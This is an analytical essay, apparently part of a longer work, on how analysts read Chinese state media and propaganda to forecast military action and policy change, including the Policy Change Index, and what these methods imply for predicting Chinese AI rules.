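Godwin and Miller also follow the ladder through four disputes over Taiwan, none of which ended in an attack. In 1991, when Taiwan's opposition party adopted a platform calling for independence, the *People's Daily* went no higher than commentator articles. In 1995 Beijing started near the top of the ladder, because Washington had surprised it by giving Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa. China's foreign minister, also a vice-premier, protested to the American ambassador the next day. After Lee made the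 trip anyway, China held military exercises over several months and fired missiles into the waters off Taiwan. In 2003 and 2004 Beijing objected to a planned referendum in Taiwan. Its first statements were fairly low-level because Washington had already made clear that it did not support independence.

The strongest warnings came in 1999, after Lee described Taiwan's relationship with the mainland as "special state-to-state". In August the *People's Daily* revived the "observer" byline, which it had not used since the 1960s. The paper carried six commentator articles on the crisis between September 7 and 16, and a communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported that the military leadership had ordered steps to mobilize for war. The warnings almost stopped after President Clinton assured Chinese leader Jiang Zemin that American policy was unchanged and a proposal to seat Taiwan in the United Nations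 failed.

Godwin and Miller use nine crises between 1950 and 2004 as their main examples of the ladder in use. By their account, China used force in four of them, in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and held back in the other five, including the one in 1999. A warning from the top of the ladder is therefore a poor predictor of an attack, though it is good evidence that Beijing cares a great deal about the matter.

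An absence of warnings is more useful. Godwin and Miller found that warnings came before every major Chinese use of force, so an analyst who sees none has good reason to think that a major attack is unlikely. The closest to an exception is January 1974, when China seized some of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam, though Beijing had threatened force over another group of islands earlier that month.

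These figures make the method look more reliable than it is, because Godwin and Miller knew how each crisis had ended when they picked out the turning points. An analyst in September 1999 who relied on the Vietnamese precedent might well have predicted war. In defense of the ladder, Beijing was warning what it would do if Taiwan went further, and Taiwan didn't. Conditional warnings like these make the method hard to score, because peace can follow either a successful threat or an empty one.

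Some warnings never appear in print. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Carter, 2021) describes how China, fearing an invasion in 1962, secretly moved troops to the Taiwan Strait and relied on American and Taiwanese intelligence to notice. This let Beijing make a credible threat without forcing anyone to back down in public.

### An editor threatens Australia

In May 2021 Hu Xijin, the editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote on Twitter that Chinese missiles would probably hit bases in Australia if Australian troops fought China over Taiwan. This seems to have been the first public Chinese threat of military action against Australia. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) uses it to show how an analyst can tell a government's warning from one editor's bluster.

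RAND looks at the strategic background, the content of the threat, its intended audience, the authority of the speaker and how widely other Chinese officials and outlets repeat it. For policymakers in a hurry, it reduces this to six questions:

- Has the foreign ministry, the defense ministry or a higher body criticized the foreign action and warned against going further?
- Have trusted go-betweens, especially former officials, delivered the same message?
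- Has China applied several rounds of nonmilitary pressure, such as trade restrictions?
- Has it moved forces closer to the area?
- Has it held military exercises nearby?
- Has it tested weapons that it would probably use in such a war?

Only the third question could be answered even partly yes. China had been putting economic pressure on Australia since 2020, but over other disputes, including Australia's support for an investigation into the origins of COVID-19. The defense ministry's spokesman had called Australian behavior irresponsible but had not threatened anything. Hu had written in English, and Chinese-language state media did not widely repeat what he wrote. RAND concluded that his threat was extremely unlikely to come from the government.

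That conclusion was surely right, but it doesn't prove much about the questions, since few people would have expected China to attack Australia that year. The questions are still sensible. Four of the six are about actions, which also influenced the White House most during the Berlin crisis.

RAND still learned something from Hu's threat, which suggested that Chinese commentators could now talk openly about war with Australia. RAND quotes the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, who thinks the *Global Times* reflects "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". The newspaper's report on Chinese experts who dismissed the American argument over an AI slowdown is best read the same way, as evidence of what an expert may say in public. Readers can learn very little from it about what Beijing has decided.

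### From the text back to the plan

A warning on the ladder is a signal, because Beijing wants its rival to notice it. Much of the older work at FBIS treated propaganda as an index instead. The analysts listened to what a government told its own people and tried to work out what its leaders must believe or expect.

The office began work in 1941. Hans Speier, a refugee from Germany, ran its German section and required his staff to distinguish levels of authority in what they heard. He traced his approach to an essay by another refugee scholar, Leo Strauss, on reading between the lines of texts written under repression. Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, later reviewed the section's work for the RAND Corporation. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, George (1955) examined the hardest part of the job, foreseeing an enemy's next initiative. In a 1959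 book, he compared the section's inferences with captured German documents, including the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister.

George found that the analysts had reasoned backward. In his model, leaders face a situation, estimate how it will develop and form a policy. The policy gives their propagandists a goal, which shapes what they broadcast. The analysts started with something they noticed in a broadcast, usually a change. They asked what effect Goebbels wanted it to have on his listeners, and then why he would want that effect now. The answer might be a plan, but it might also be a fear, an expectation or bad news from the front.

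Harold Graves, who organized FBIS, explained this to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. His parents ask who won, and he answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know he lost. Similarly, Graves said, German broadcasts about enemy atrocities might mean that the war was going badly for Germany. The CIA's 1988 memo points out that the congressmen knew how small boys talk after a fight but not what German radio broadcast after a defeat. To persuade them, Graves would have needed earlier cases in which the Germans had used atrocity stories to distract attention from their losses.

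The best example of the method comes from British analysts in 1943, when German propagandists were promising their public that new weapons would take revenge on Britain. The analysts assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in their own strength, and concluded that some such weapon existed. They also assumed that he would avoid promising revenge more than about three months before he could deliver it, so they could estimate from the timing of the promises when German leaders expected to use the weapon. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the book in the CIA's files, calls this work brilliant and adds that the American analysts did less well on the same problem.

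Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, the Americans also missed German thinking about the region. Nobody had told them to look for signs that the Germans were worried about it, and they kept searching for German views on an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

George accepted that leaders planning a surprise may choose not to prepare their public for it, which would leave analysts with nothing to read. But before long, leaders have to tell their own officials what to do. Myron Rush, another former FBIS analyst, argued that Soviet leaders did this through the press, in texts that only some readers could fully understand. An outsider who learns to read such texts is reading something close to an internal instruction.

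### Counting words or noticing one

When Graves started, he had no idea how to analyze foreign propaganda. Someone told him that to be scientific, his staff should sort the broadcasts into categories and count them. They did, and soon found they could see the patterns without counting. At the Library of Congress, the political scientist Harold Lasswell was developing more elaborate ways of measuring content, but FBIS found these simplified the material too much and took too long for its deadlines. It also abandoned a coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped design. A decade later, American soldiers in Korea tried to chart the themes of enemy leaflets but gave up because the leaflets reached them too irregularly.

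Analysts who count words assume that a government talks most about what matters most to it, while those who look for one telling change assume that official writers follow rules, so any departure is deliberate. The second assumption worked better for Chinese warnings. By 1971 the phrase "serious warning" was extremely common and meant almost nothing, while the threats of December 1978 were alarming because they were rare.

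Counting protects analysts from seeing only what they expect to see. The CIA's reviewer thought the two camps were arguing over the wrong question and should have asked how to combine their methods for a given problem. Software can now count the words in decades of the *People's Daily*, so the old complaint that counting takes too long for analysts on deadline mostly no longer applies.

Silence can also be a telling change if the government would normally have spoken. The *People's Daily* had run six commentator articles on Taiwan in ten days in September 1999, so its sudden silence was good evidence that the crisis was over. Silence was weaker evidence in a wartime case. Before an Allied landing in Italy, American monitors listened for any sign that the Germans knew it was coming. They heard none, and the troops met little resistance. But a German command that had discovered the plan would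 also have wanted to keep quiet about it, so the silence was about as likely whether or not the Germans knew, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The record

George concluded that the German section had been right in 81 percent of its inferences. His study is the most thorough test of this kind of reading. He had documents that Nazi leaders never meant outsiders to see, and the CIA's reviewer counts 20 case studies in which he compared the analysts' reasoning with the historical record.

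The 81 percent figure covers only the inferences George could score. Many of these concerned what German leaders thought or expected, so it doesn't measure how often the analysts correctly predicted German actions. The CIA's 1988 memo repeats the percentage without saying how many inferences it is based on. If there were 100, chance alone could easily have moved the result by eight points in either direction. The figure also doesn't show how hard the inferences were. If a well-informed newspaper reader would have been right 70 percent of the time, the specialists added 11 points. George had also been on the team whose work he was grading. By 1988 nobody had published a comparable study of the FBIS analysts who worked on other countries during the war.

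The method's most striking success came in the Korean War. In *Critical Situations in the Far East*, an estimate dated October 12, 1950, the CIA saw "no convincing indications" that China meant to intervene on a full scale. The agency knew about statements by Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, troop movements to Manchuria, and propaganda accusing the Americans of atrocities and border violations, but it discounted all three. Chinese troops entered North Korea about a week later.

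According to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, FBIS analysts estimated on November 1, 1950 that the Chinese force in Korea numbered 100,000 or more, possibly several times as many. Other intelligence organizations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The FBIS analysts relied only on the very unusual propaganda campaign inside China. They presumably reasoned that Beijing would not prepare its people for a major war over a few volunteers. On November 8, the CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950) still gave a figure of 30,000 to 40,000. Terrazas judges the FBIS estimate fairly accurate.

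This inference was impressive, but it was about something that had already happened. In October, the CIA had faced the harder question of what China intended, and got it wrong despite having public statements and propaganda to work from. That failure is probably more relevant to an AI negotiator.

FBIS analysts also reviewed old broadcasts to see what they could have foreseen. According to Terrazas, they concluded that their method would have predicted the 1948 break between Moscow and the Yugoslav leader Tito, perhaps several weeks in advance. They thought it might also have revealed the coming Berlin blockade and Soviet intentions in Korea. These claims deserve little weight because the analysts already knew which country and month to look at, and in hindsight almost any coolness in a broadcast looks like a clue. A fair test would have to include the communist leaders whom Moscow treated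 coolly but never broke with.

### Was it hazardous to go beyond the text?

The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence combined information from many sources into reports on the latest events. In May 1954, as Terrazas recounts, it argued that propaganda analysts should draw conclusions only about the nature and direction of the propaganda itself. It called any further conclusions "dangerous" and "hazardous".

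In the CIA's *Inspector General's Questions Concerning Propaganda Analysis and OCI's Memo, 'Propaganda Highlights'* (1955), the office gave the example of specialists reporting that Chinese propaganda about liberating Taiwan had never been so plentiful or so belligerent. The office held that deciding whether an attack was coming would still require all the other available information. China did not invade, so an analyst who had treated the volume of propaganda as a forecast would have been wrong.

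This probably reflected some rivalry, since the office was claiming the most interesting part of the job for itself. It also put out its own weekly memo on Soviet propaganda, which President Eisenhower liked enough to have sent to him in Denver.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote long-range estimates, was much more favorable. In the CIA's *Overall Requirements for Propaganda Analysis* (1954), he called the specialists' studies of Albania, Yugoslavia and East Germany extremely useful. The Soviet bloc kept its secrets so well that he could not ignore what it published. He also thought people with long experience and full files did this work best, although every analyst of the Soviet Union did a little of it.

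Kent was enthusiastic about the specialists' work, but he complained that too few studies had tested the generalizations about Soviet propagandists' behavior on which their conclusions rested. He suggested going back to the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, where analysts could compare Moscow's broadcasts at the time with captured German documents that showed what had been happening in secret. He also wanted someone to extract the assumptions from all the old FBIS analyses and keep testing them.

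Kent's argument from scarcity is also a reason for caution, because nobody can check a conclusion that can't be reached by other means. The Office of Current Intelligence was right that a change in propaganda and its meaning are separate findings, so it makes sense to report both, separately. If an analyst writes that a phrase has appeared for the first time in sixteen years, any colleague with the files can confirm it. If she adds that the government has therefore decided on war, the colleague can dispute that inference and still accept the first statement.

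A RAND study from the same period recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts so that their conclusions would count as independent evidence. This is good advice because an expert on Chinese texts who has already read the intelligence reports will tend to find in the texts what the reports led him to expect.

### When the subject is a technical policy

Kent thought the method applied to domestic policy as well as war. His questions for the specialists included whether Soviet leaders had decided to slow forced industrialization and whether they had changed their attitudes to divorce and thrift. He also asked how Chinese leaders prepared the public for shifts in economic policy and how they explained those shifts afterwards. AI policy is closer to these subjects than to the invasion of Vietnam, and several parts of the method have to change to suit it.

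Most of the ladder used to read Chinese warnings does not apply to AI rules. Those warnings climb from press briefings to editorials because Beijing wants a foreign government to notice. Officials who write a testing rule for AI models want companies to follow it, and they can achieve that without any coverage in the *People's Daily*. It matters more whether the text is a law, a ministry's regulation or a voluntary standard. High-level comment is still useful as evidence that the leadership is paying attention. But analysts can infer very little from its absence about whether a rule is coming, even though the same silence is very informative before a war.

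Stock phrases are also less helpful for AI. "China's forbearance has limits" is a serious threat because Beijing attacked Vietnam after using it. The demand that AI stay "under human control" appears often in speeches, but there is no known case in which China stopped a profitable model for that reason, so analysts can't use past conduct to judge what it means. Until there is such a case, they might do better to study how Beijing has handled other dangerous technologies, and whether strong language about them was followed by strict rules.

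George's backward reasoning is more useful here, but the analyst starts by asking what problem the drafters were trying to solve and who would have to change their behavior, rather than what effect a propagandist wanted. There may be several answers, because technical texts such as China's 2025 standard on generative AI have many authors. If a clause on testing became weaker between drafts, the leadership might have lost interest, or an engineer might have pointed out that the test didn't work.

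FBIS analysts had always assumed that a departure from the usual Soviet line signaled a new policy, a dispute or a change of tactics. In 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev was allowing Soviet editors more freedom, so a departure might just be one editor's opinion. A memo that year proposed working out the new rules of the Soviet media before drawing conclusions from exceptions to them. Analysts of AI policy need the same groundwork, such as learning how much Chinese technical standards usually change between drafts and who usually asks for the changes. Chinese readers of American policy need it even more, because American officials often contradict each other in public.

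The reader also needs technical training. A political analyst will notice that a new draft mentions loss of control, but an engineer is more likely to notice that it sets no threshold for the tests or gives nobody the authority to shut a system down. The Americans who missed North Africa were skilled readers looking for the wrong things, and analysts could easily make the same mistake with a document about AI.

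Technical language can also hide a political message. During a dispute over the Scarborough Shoal in 2012, China restricted imports of Philippine bananas, saying inspectors had found pests. As Carter recounts, Beijing never officially linked the restrictions to the dispute, although a vice foreign minister hinted at a connection. A ban on a foreign AI model for "safety" reasons could be the same kind of measure. Before treating it as evidence of concern about AI, an analyst should check what else the two governments were arguing about that month and whether Chinese models with the same fault stayed on the market.

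Both governments have a familiar vocabulary for military threats. Godwin and Miller note that American officials move from saying that no option is off the table to saying that all options are on it, and then mention the military option by name. Experienced readers in Beijing know roughly what each step means. There is no such scale for AI. If an American official told Beijing next year that an AI incident was "serious", Chinese analysts would have no earlier cases to compare it with, and would struggle to judge how serious it was unless the two governments had already agreed on a set of grades.

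## What machine reading adds and how well it predicts

Software can read every article in the *People's Daily* and apply the same rule to each one, including those from weeks when nothing happened. Godwin and Miller studied crises whose outcomes they already knew. A program that scores the newspaper for every day or quarter can, in principle, show how often a change in the newspaper came before a change in policy and how often no policy change followed.

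### Guessing what belongs on the front page

The best-known attempt is the Policy Change Index, which the economists Chan and Zhong (2018) introduced in *Reading China*. Party leaders control the *People's Daily* closely, and the general secretary has to approve its most important editorials. Chan and Zhong reason that the Party prepares officials and the public before it changes policy, so the newspaper's content should change first. In February 1977, for example, the newspaper published a promise to uphold whatever Mao had decided. In May 1978 it undercut that promise with an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began that December.

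Chan and Zhong collected 1,910,989 articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, of which 11.8 percent had appeared on the front page. They calculate the index for each quarter as follows:

1. Take the articles from the previous five years and set a fifth of them aside.
2. Train a neural network on the rest to guess, from an article's text, length and date, whether it appeared on the front page.
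3. Measure how well the network guesses on the articles set aside.
4. Measure how well it guesses on the new quarter's articles.
5. Take the difference between the two scores, ignoring its sign.

The network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. It then processes the words in order and combines the result with the other facts about the article.

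The score in steps 3 and 4 is called F1. It combines precision, the share of the network's front-page guesses that are right, with recall, the share of real front-page articles that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Policy Change Index = | F1 on the past five years − F1 on the new quarter |

Plain accuracy would be useless here, because a program that predicted no article would make the front page would be right about 88 percent of the time. Its recall and F1 would both be zero. In an invented example, a network has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7 on the old articles, giving an F1 of about 0.75. On the new quarter, precision falls to 0.6 and recall to 0.5, giving an F1 of about 0.55. The index is the difference between the two F1 scores, 0.2.

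The index also rises when the network suddenly gets better at predicting the front page, as happened in early 1993. Reformers and conservatives had both shaped the paper over the previous five years, which made its front page hard to predict, and then the reformers' priorities prevailed. In early 2004 the network did worse because editors had started putting subjects on the front page that they used to leave on the inside pages.

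The index shows that something has changed but not what, so Chan and Zhong had to read some of the misclassified articles. For 1993, they took 75 older articles that the network had wrongly classified as front-page and 75 that it had correctly classified as front-page, and sorted them by topic. The network's mistakes then became much rarer in articles on private enterprise and on reforming state companies, and they took these topics to be the new priorities. For 2004, they looked at articles that editors had unexpectedly promoted and found more about rural support and social safety nets. They sorted the articles by their own judgment, already knowing what had happened next.

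### Hits and misses before 2018

Chan and Zhong compared the index with a list of major events drawn from histories of the Chinese economy.

| Event | Date | What the index did |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Rose months before |
| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | Gave no advance warning |
| Economic reform begins | December 1978 | Rose months before |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform | June 1989 | Did not react |
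| Reform speeds up | November 1993 | Rose in the first quarter of 1993 |
| Reform slows down | October 2005 | Rose in the first quarter of 2004 |
| Stimulus after the financial crisis | November 2008 | Gave no advance warning |
| Xi's Maoist revival and market reform plan | April and November 2013 | Rose in the first quarter of 2013 |

They explain each miss. Mao concealed his plans in 1966, the stimulus was a response to a sudden shock, and on June 4, 1989 the newspaper ran only one short article about the suppression. The explanations are convincing, but secret plans and sudden shocks are what a foreign government most wants to be warned about. If a Chinese AI model caused a disaster, Beijing's response would probably resemble the stimulus more than the reforms of 1978.

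Chan and Zhong also report no major false alarms. This is hard to check because they don't specify how high the index must rise to count as a spike or how soon an event must follow. They count the spike of early 2004 as predicting an event seven quarters later. An index that spiked at random in one quarter out of ten would have a 52 percent chance of spiking at least once in any seven quarters, so a match within that window is weak evidence that the index predicts events.

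Some successful predictions also depend on how historians date the event. The Party endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy" in October 1992, before the spike of early 1993, so news readers already knew which way policy was heading. The 2004 case is better, since Hu Jintao first used his slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society" that September, after the index had risen. The 2013 spike came before two conflicting initiatives, a revival of Maoist ideology and a renewal of market reform, and either one alone could have been counted as a successful prediction.

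Nobody could have calculated these historical values at the time, because the word embedding came from the newspaper's full text up to 2017. A network meant to represent a reader in 1965 therefore used word meanings partly learned from later decades. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this problem but say an embedding trained only on earlier text would have been worse. The effect on the results is probably small, because the network was never given future front pages.

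### How the index did after publication

In March 2019, Chan and Zhong predicted in *Will China Fold on Structural Issues?* that Beijing would not soon give way on technology transfer, intellectual property or state subsidies. Many Americans at the time expected China to make large concessions to end its trade war with the United States. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Year in Review* (2019) reported that trade talks had not produced a comprehensive agreement, and attributed this partly to China's commitment to state control of the economy.

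This forecast was published before the outcome and went against the mood of the time. It is still hard to score, because the partial deal the two governments signed in January 2020 included Chinese promises on intellectual property and technology transfer. It was also a forecast that a government would keep doing what it had been doing, and such forecasts are usually right.

The second success claimed by the index's supporters is weaker. The Mercatus Center's policy brief *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves* says the index detected a new emphasis on military power in 2020, a few months before Chinese jets began crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait and Chinese troops confronted Indian ones. But Zhong and Chan published that reading in August 2020, in The Dominion Post's *What AI tells us about U.S.-China relations*, using data up to the end of June.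 By the time the article appeared, the jets had already crossed the line and the deadliest clash with India had taken place, on June 15. The article warned of a possible "hot war" but called it "anybody's guess" whether and when Xi would act, so almost nothing that followed could have proved it wrong.

When China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, the newspaper seems to have changed its message only after the policy changed. Sinocism's *China's Political Discourse December 2022* counts 16 commentaries that month under one of the paper's official pen names, five of them with "optimization" in the headline. They justified a reversal already under way. China Leadership Monitor likewise describes a propaganda machine fully mobilized after the policy had ended. An index that relies on the Party preparing the public for policy changes has little evidence to draw on when the Party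 explains a change only afterwards.

The Policy Change Index is hard to test without agreed outcomes, as its reading for the second quarter of 2024 shows. Its newsletter, *All the Chinese President's Men*, reported no sign of major change, with the index near its all-time low, and added that this "may or may not be the calm before the storm". Eighteen days after the quarter ended, the Central Committee adopted a reform resolution in which it promised oversight of AI safety. Nobody had specified in advance what would count as a major change, so the index was wrong if the resolution qualifies and right if it mostly continued existing policy.

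The index's readings for past periods may also change. When the index was new, Mai reported in *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily* that it showed Xi's priorities had stayed essentially the same since he took power. By April 2019, Chan and Zhong were describing a spike in early 2018. Mai's article may have simplified the finding, but Chan and Zhong also tell users of their code that results will change as the models improve. Such changes are normal for software, but they make past forecasts hard to check unless someone keeps the old readings. Outsiders can't easily recreate those readings because the code is public but the newspaper data are not. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Policy Simulation Library*, the code last changed in October 2024.

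### Hong Kong through the lens of 1989

The quarterly index was too slow to warn of a crackdown on the Hong Kong protests of 2019, so Chan and Zhong built a daily one. They trained a program on the *People's Daily*'s coverage of the 1989 Tiananmen protests to estimate an article's date from its wording. As the crackdown approached, the paper had switched from writing about "protesters" to writing about "rioters". Chan and Zhong then used the program to match each day's articles about Hong Kong to a date in 1989. They took a date close to June 4, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, as a sign that another crackdown was near.

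On August 5, 2019, during a Chinese anti-riot drill near the Hong Kong border, the coverage matched that of May 26, 1989. Chan and Zhong's *The "Value" of Propaganda* also describes how the index responded to relations with Washington. On October 14, after China and the United States agreed to sign a first trade deal, the index fell back to the equivalent of May 8, 1989. Three days later, after the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill on human rights in Hong Kong, it had moved forward to May 16.

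The army never attacked the protesters. Beijing tightened its control in 2020 by imposing a national security law, which led to arrests rather than a massacre. The index was therefore wrong as a countdown throughout 2019. Chan and Zhong also call it a barometer of tension, and it did rise and fall with events, but news headlines also tracked those events.

*Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (Chan and Zhong, 2021) states that the method assumes that a well-formed precedent exists and that the government is following the same strategy as before. The second assumption turned out to be false. The program also could not indicate that Hong Kong was unlike Tiananmen, because it could only output dates in 1989.

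The Policy Change Index website also covers Hong Kong's 2014 protests, for which the index was lower than in 2019 and falling. This is some evidence that the index can distinguish a more serious confrontation from a milder one, although neither ended with the army on the streets. According to the website, the 2019 readings stayed within three weeks of the June 4 line all year, but May 8 is almost four weeks away. Chan and Zhong may have recalculated the series, which would explain the discrepancy.

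Researchers have also used precedent to estimate hidden facts. A related index compares coverage of Covid-19 with coverage of the 2003 SARS epidemic. In *Words Speak Louder Than Numbers*, Zhong reports a large gap between the severity the index implies and China's official case count. Better records might eventually confirm this estimate, which is rarely possible with an estimate of intentions.

### Implied threats against Taiwan

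Political scientists disagree about whether tough language from an authoritarian government makes military action more likely. If leaders lose domestic support when they back down, threats should come before action. But experiments suggest that citizens may applaud a vague threat even when nothing follows, in which case leaders can make threats instead of acting. *Forecasting the use of force* (Wong, 2026) tested both ideas on China's treatment of Taiwan from 2016 to 2022.

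Wong first needed a list of phrases that imply harm without naming an action or a date. He trained a word embedding on the foreign affairs coverage in more than two million *People's Daily* articles published between 1949 and 2023. Starting from "consequences" (后果), "all consequences" and "serious consequences", he searched it for words that the newspaper used in similar ways under each of five leaders. He and two research assistants reduced the resulting 1,160 different words to 19 phrases, leaving out explicit threats, such as responding with force, and phrases that were merely hostile.

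He then scored 1,111 articles with Taiwan in the title:

score = number of threatening phrases ÷ number of words × 100

One such phrase in a 500-word article gives a score of 0.2. The highest score for any article was 2.06. Wong averaged the scores for each of the 2,557 days in the period and compared the daily averages with a database that codes international events from news reports. He counted a day as an escalation if the database recorded China "fighting" Taiwan, the most severe category in the database.

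Each additional point in the previous day's score multiplied the odds of escalation by 2.7, just as a likelihood ratio would. If the probability of escalation after a day with a score of zero is 5 percent, the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 0.142, or a probability of about 12 percent. The 5 percent is illustrative, and a lower starting probability would give lower odds and a lower final probability.

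| Previous day's score | Chance of escalation, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 (one phrase in 500 words) | 6% | 1.2% |
| 1 (five phrases in 500 words) | 12% | 2.7% |
| 2.06 (the highest for any article) | 29% | 7% |

Wong's result is evidence that the threats carry information and are not only bluster. But at the 5 percent starting point, an analyst who raised an alarm after every day with a score of 1 would be wrong about seven times out of eight. An article with one threatening phrase would hardly change the estimate.

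The result also depends on how Wong treated days without articles. At least 1,446 of the 2,557 days had none, and he scored those days zero, so a day without an article looks the same as a day with a mild one. If the newspaper covers Taiwan more when tension is high, part of the effect might come from an article appearing at all, whatever its wording. Wong checked this by leaving out the zeros in a version that used averages over several days, and the result held. A direct comparison of mild and threatening articles would be more convincing.

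The outcome data are a bigger worry. China did not invade Taiwan or seize any territory from it between 2016 and 2022, so most of the days coded as fighting presumably involved exercises, flights near the island or database errors. Wong excluded events coded as verbal threats, but he acknowledges that coding from news reports can confuse words with actions. A week of heavy news coverage of Taiwan could raise the number of both threats and recorded clashes.

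Beijing's statements and its military actions may also have the same cause. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and Beijing responded with furious statements and then large military exercises. Anyone who knew about the visit could have predicted trouble without counting phrases. Wong allowed for the year, earlier scores and the previous day's escalation, but not for what Taipei and Washington had just done, so it is unclear how much the phrases would add for a reader who follows the news.

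Wong also fitted his model to the same seven years that it describes. To show that the method can forecast, he would have to keep the phrases and the 2.7 figure unchanged, apply them to later years and compare the results with a simple base rate. The forecasts would still reach only a few days ahead. That would help a commander decide whether to put ships on alert, but officials negotiating a treaty need to know what Beijing will do over several years.

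Godwin and Miller found that China's strongest warnings were often not followed by an attack. Wong's finding is compatible with theirs because he predicted smaller acts that are much more common than war.

### What annoys Beijing

Word counts can also measure how a government reacts to pressure. For *China, DIME, and innovative deterrence methodology* (2025), Fisher, Klein and colleagues gathered about 1.2 million English-language articles from the *Global Times*, the *People's Daily* and China's foreign ministry. They searched for terms that stood for four kinds of foreign pressure and scored each article's tone with ready-made lists of positive and negative words. Their main comparison covers April 2009 to December 2022.

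| Subject of the article | Average tone, *People's Daily* | Average tone, *Global Times* |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Diplomatic, such as UN human rights work | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Military, such as exercises and arms sales | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Economic, such as sanctions | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Information, such as Freedom House reports | −6.7 | −9.6 |

Articles that mentioned groups such as Freedom House or Human Rights Watch had by far the most negative tone. Fisher and colleagues conclude that public criticism of censorship and human rights abuses bothers Beijing more than military exercises do, and that such criticism could help deter China.

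The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. One word list was designed for short social media posts and the other for customer reviews. An article denying a report of torture has to mention torture, so it will get a low score however calmly it is written. One of the search terms for information was "propaganda", which is usually a negative word in English. The scores also range from −255 to 274, which suggests that they are totals for whole articles. Long documents would then get more extreme scores than short ones, which may partly explain why the foreign ministry averaged about 48 while the two newspapers averaged less than 5.

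English texts also show only what Beijing chooses to tell foreigners. From 2020 the foreign ministry published hundreds of English articles a year, up from dozens, and negative ones became more common. The ministry may have become angrier or started translating more of its angry statements. Studying the Chinese originals could help distinguish between these explanations.

Fisher and colleagues also did not test whether criticism changed what China did, or whether a harsh article made retaliation more likely. If American officials criticized the safety of a Chinese AI model and the *Global Times* reacted furiously, the researchers' method would show that the criticism had hurt, but not whether the developer was going to fix the model.

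Counting words is more reliable for detecting changes in vocabulary. Fisher and colleagues noticed that in 2021 China's English-language state media suddenly began using "Xizang", the Chinese name, much more often in place of "Tibet". Anyone can check that result, and it doesn't depend on a list of words classed as negative.

### Language models as readers

A large language model can answer questions that a word list can't, such as whether a clause binds companies or encourages them. It can also compare hundreds of drafts in the time a specialist needs for one. But a model that classifies clauses well may still be poor at predicting which ones a government will enforce, so the two abilities need separate tests.

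In 2024, the Policy Change Index team launched an index that uses language models to judge from the *People's Daily* how close each of 28 senior Chinese politicians is to Xi. According to the team's newsletter, Foreign Minister Qin Gang's score began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before rumors of his removal surfaced. But Qin was last seen in public on June 25, so the score began to fall just as the newspaper had no new appearances to report, and a simple count of his name would probably have shown the same decline.

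The newsletter said the index "seems to predict" the fortunes of some officials, but it gave no accuracy figures. Readers can't judge the index without knowing how many officials' scores fell with no harm to their careers. In a later issue, the Policy Change Index reported that Premier Li Qiang was becoming more prominent while Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, had stalled. It suggested that the contest between them might be settled, but it didn't define what winning would mean.

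Historical tests of language models have a serious flaw, because the models' training data may include what happened next. A model trained in 2024 was very likely trained on reports that Qin lost his job, which may affect how it interprets an article from June 2023. Wong's phrase list has a milder version of this problem. He built it from articles that ran past the end of the period he tested, so his program could pick up later word usage, but it stored no account of events.

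Removing names and dates from the documents helps only a little, because a model may recognize a well-known speech from a single sentence. The clean test is to use documents published after the model's training ended and to record its forecasts before the outcomes are known. Researchers also have to use the same model version throughout, because a newer one may have been trained on text about the events being predicted.

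A model's reading of the Central Committee's 2024 resolution in English depends partly on whether the translator rendered *anquan*, which can mean either, as "safety" or "security". To check for this, an analyst can ask the model the same question about the Chinese text and each translation. If the answers differ, some of what looked like Chinese policy came from the translator. If they agree, the model may still be wrong in both languages, particularly about an ambiguous word like *anquan*.

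High accuracy can also be misleading when what the model is looking for is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 Chinese policy documents contain a real requirement to prevent loss of control. A model that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of document will find 95 of the 100, but it will also wrongly flag 495 of the others. Only 16 percent of the documents it flags will contain the requirement, and its F1 score will be about 0.28. This is tolerable if a specialist reads all 590 flagged documents, which is much quicker than reading 10,000. But reporting 590 in a briefing as a measure of Chinese concern about AI would be a serious error.

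### Predicting AI policy

The closest precedent for predicting AI rules may be Hsu and Fan's *Predicting Chinese Banking Policy Incidence* (2021), which tried to predict how many rules China's banking regulator would issue each month between February 2005 and December 2017. How often the *People's Daily* mentioned economic reform or financial risk did not help predict this number, and neither did interest rates or inflation. The useful predictors were the number of rules issued by the foreign exchange regulator and the number of construction policies issued by the State Council, China's cabinet.

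Hsu and Fan's work was exploratory. They tried many predictors, so one or two could have succeeded by chance, and they predicted only the number of rules, not their content. Still, the finding makes sense, because regulators write most technical rules without a campaign in the Party's newspaper, and they pay attention to each other. Someone predicting Chinese rules on testing AI models would probably learn more from the internet regulator, the science ministry and the standards committees than from the front page of the *People's Daily*. Even when AI safety reached a Central Committee resolution, in July 2024, it was one clause in a long document about reform.

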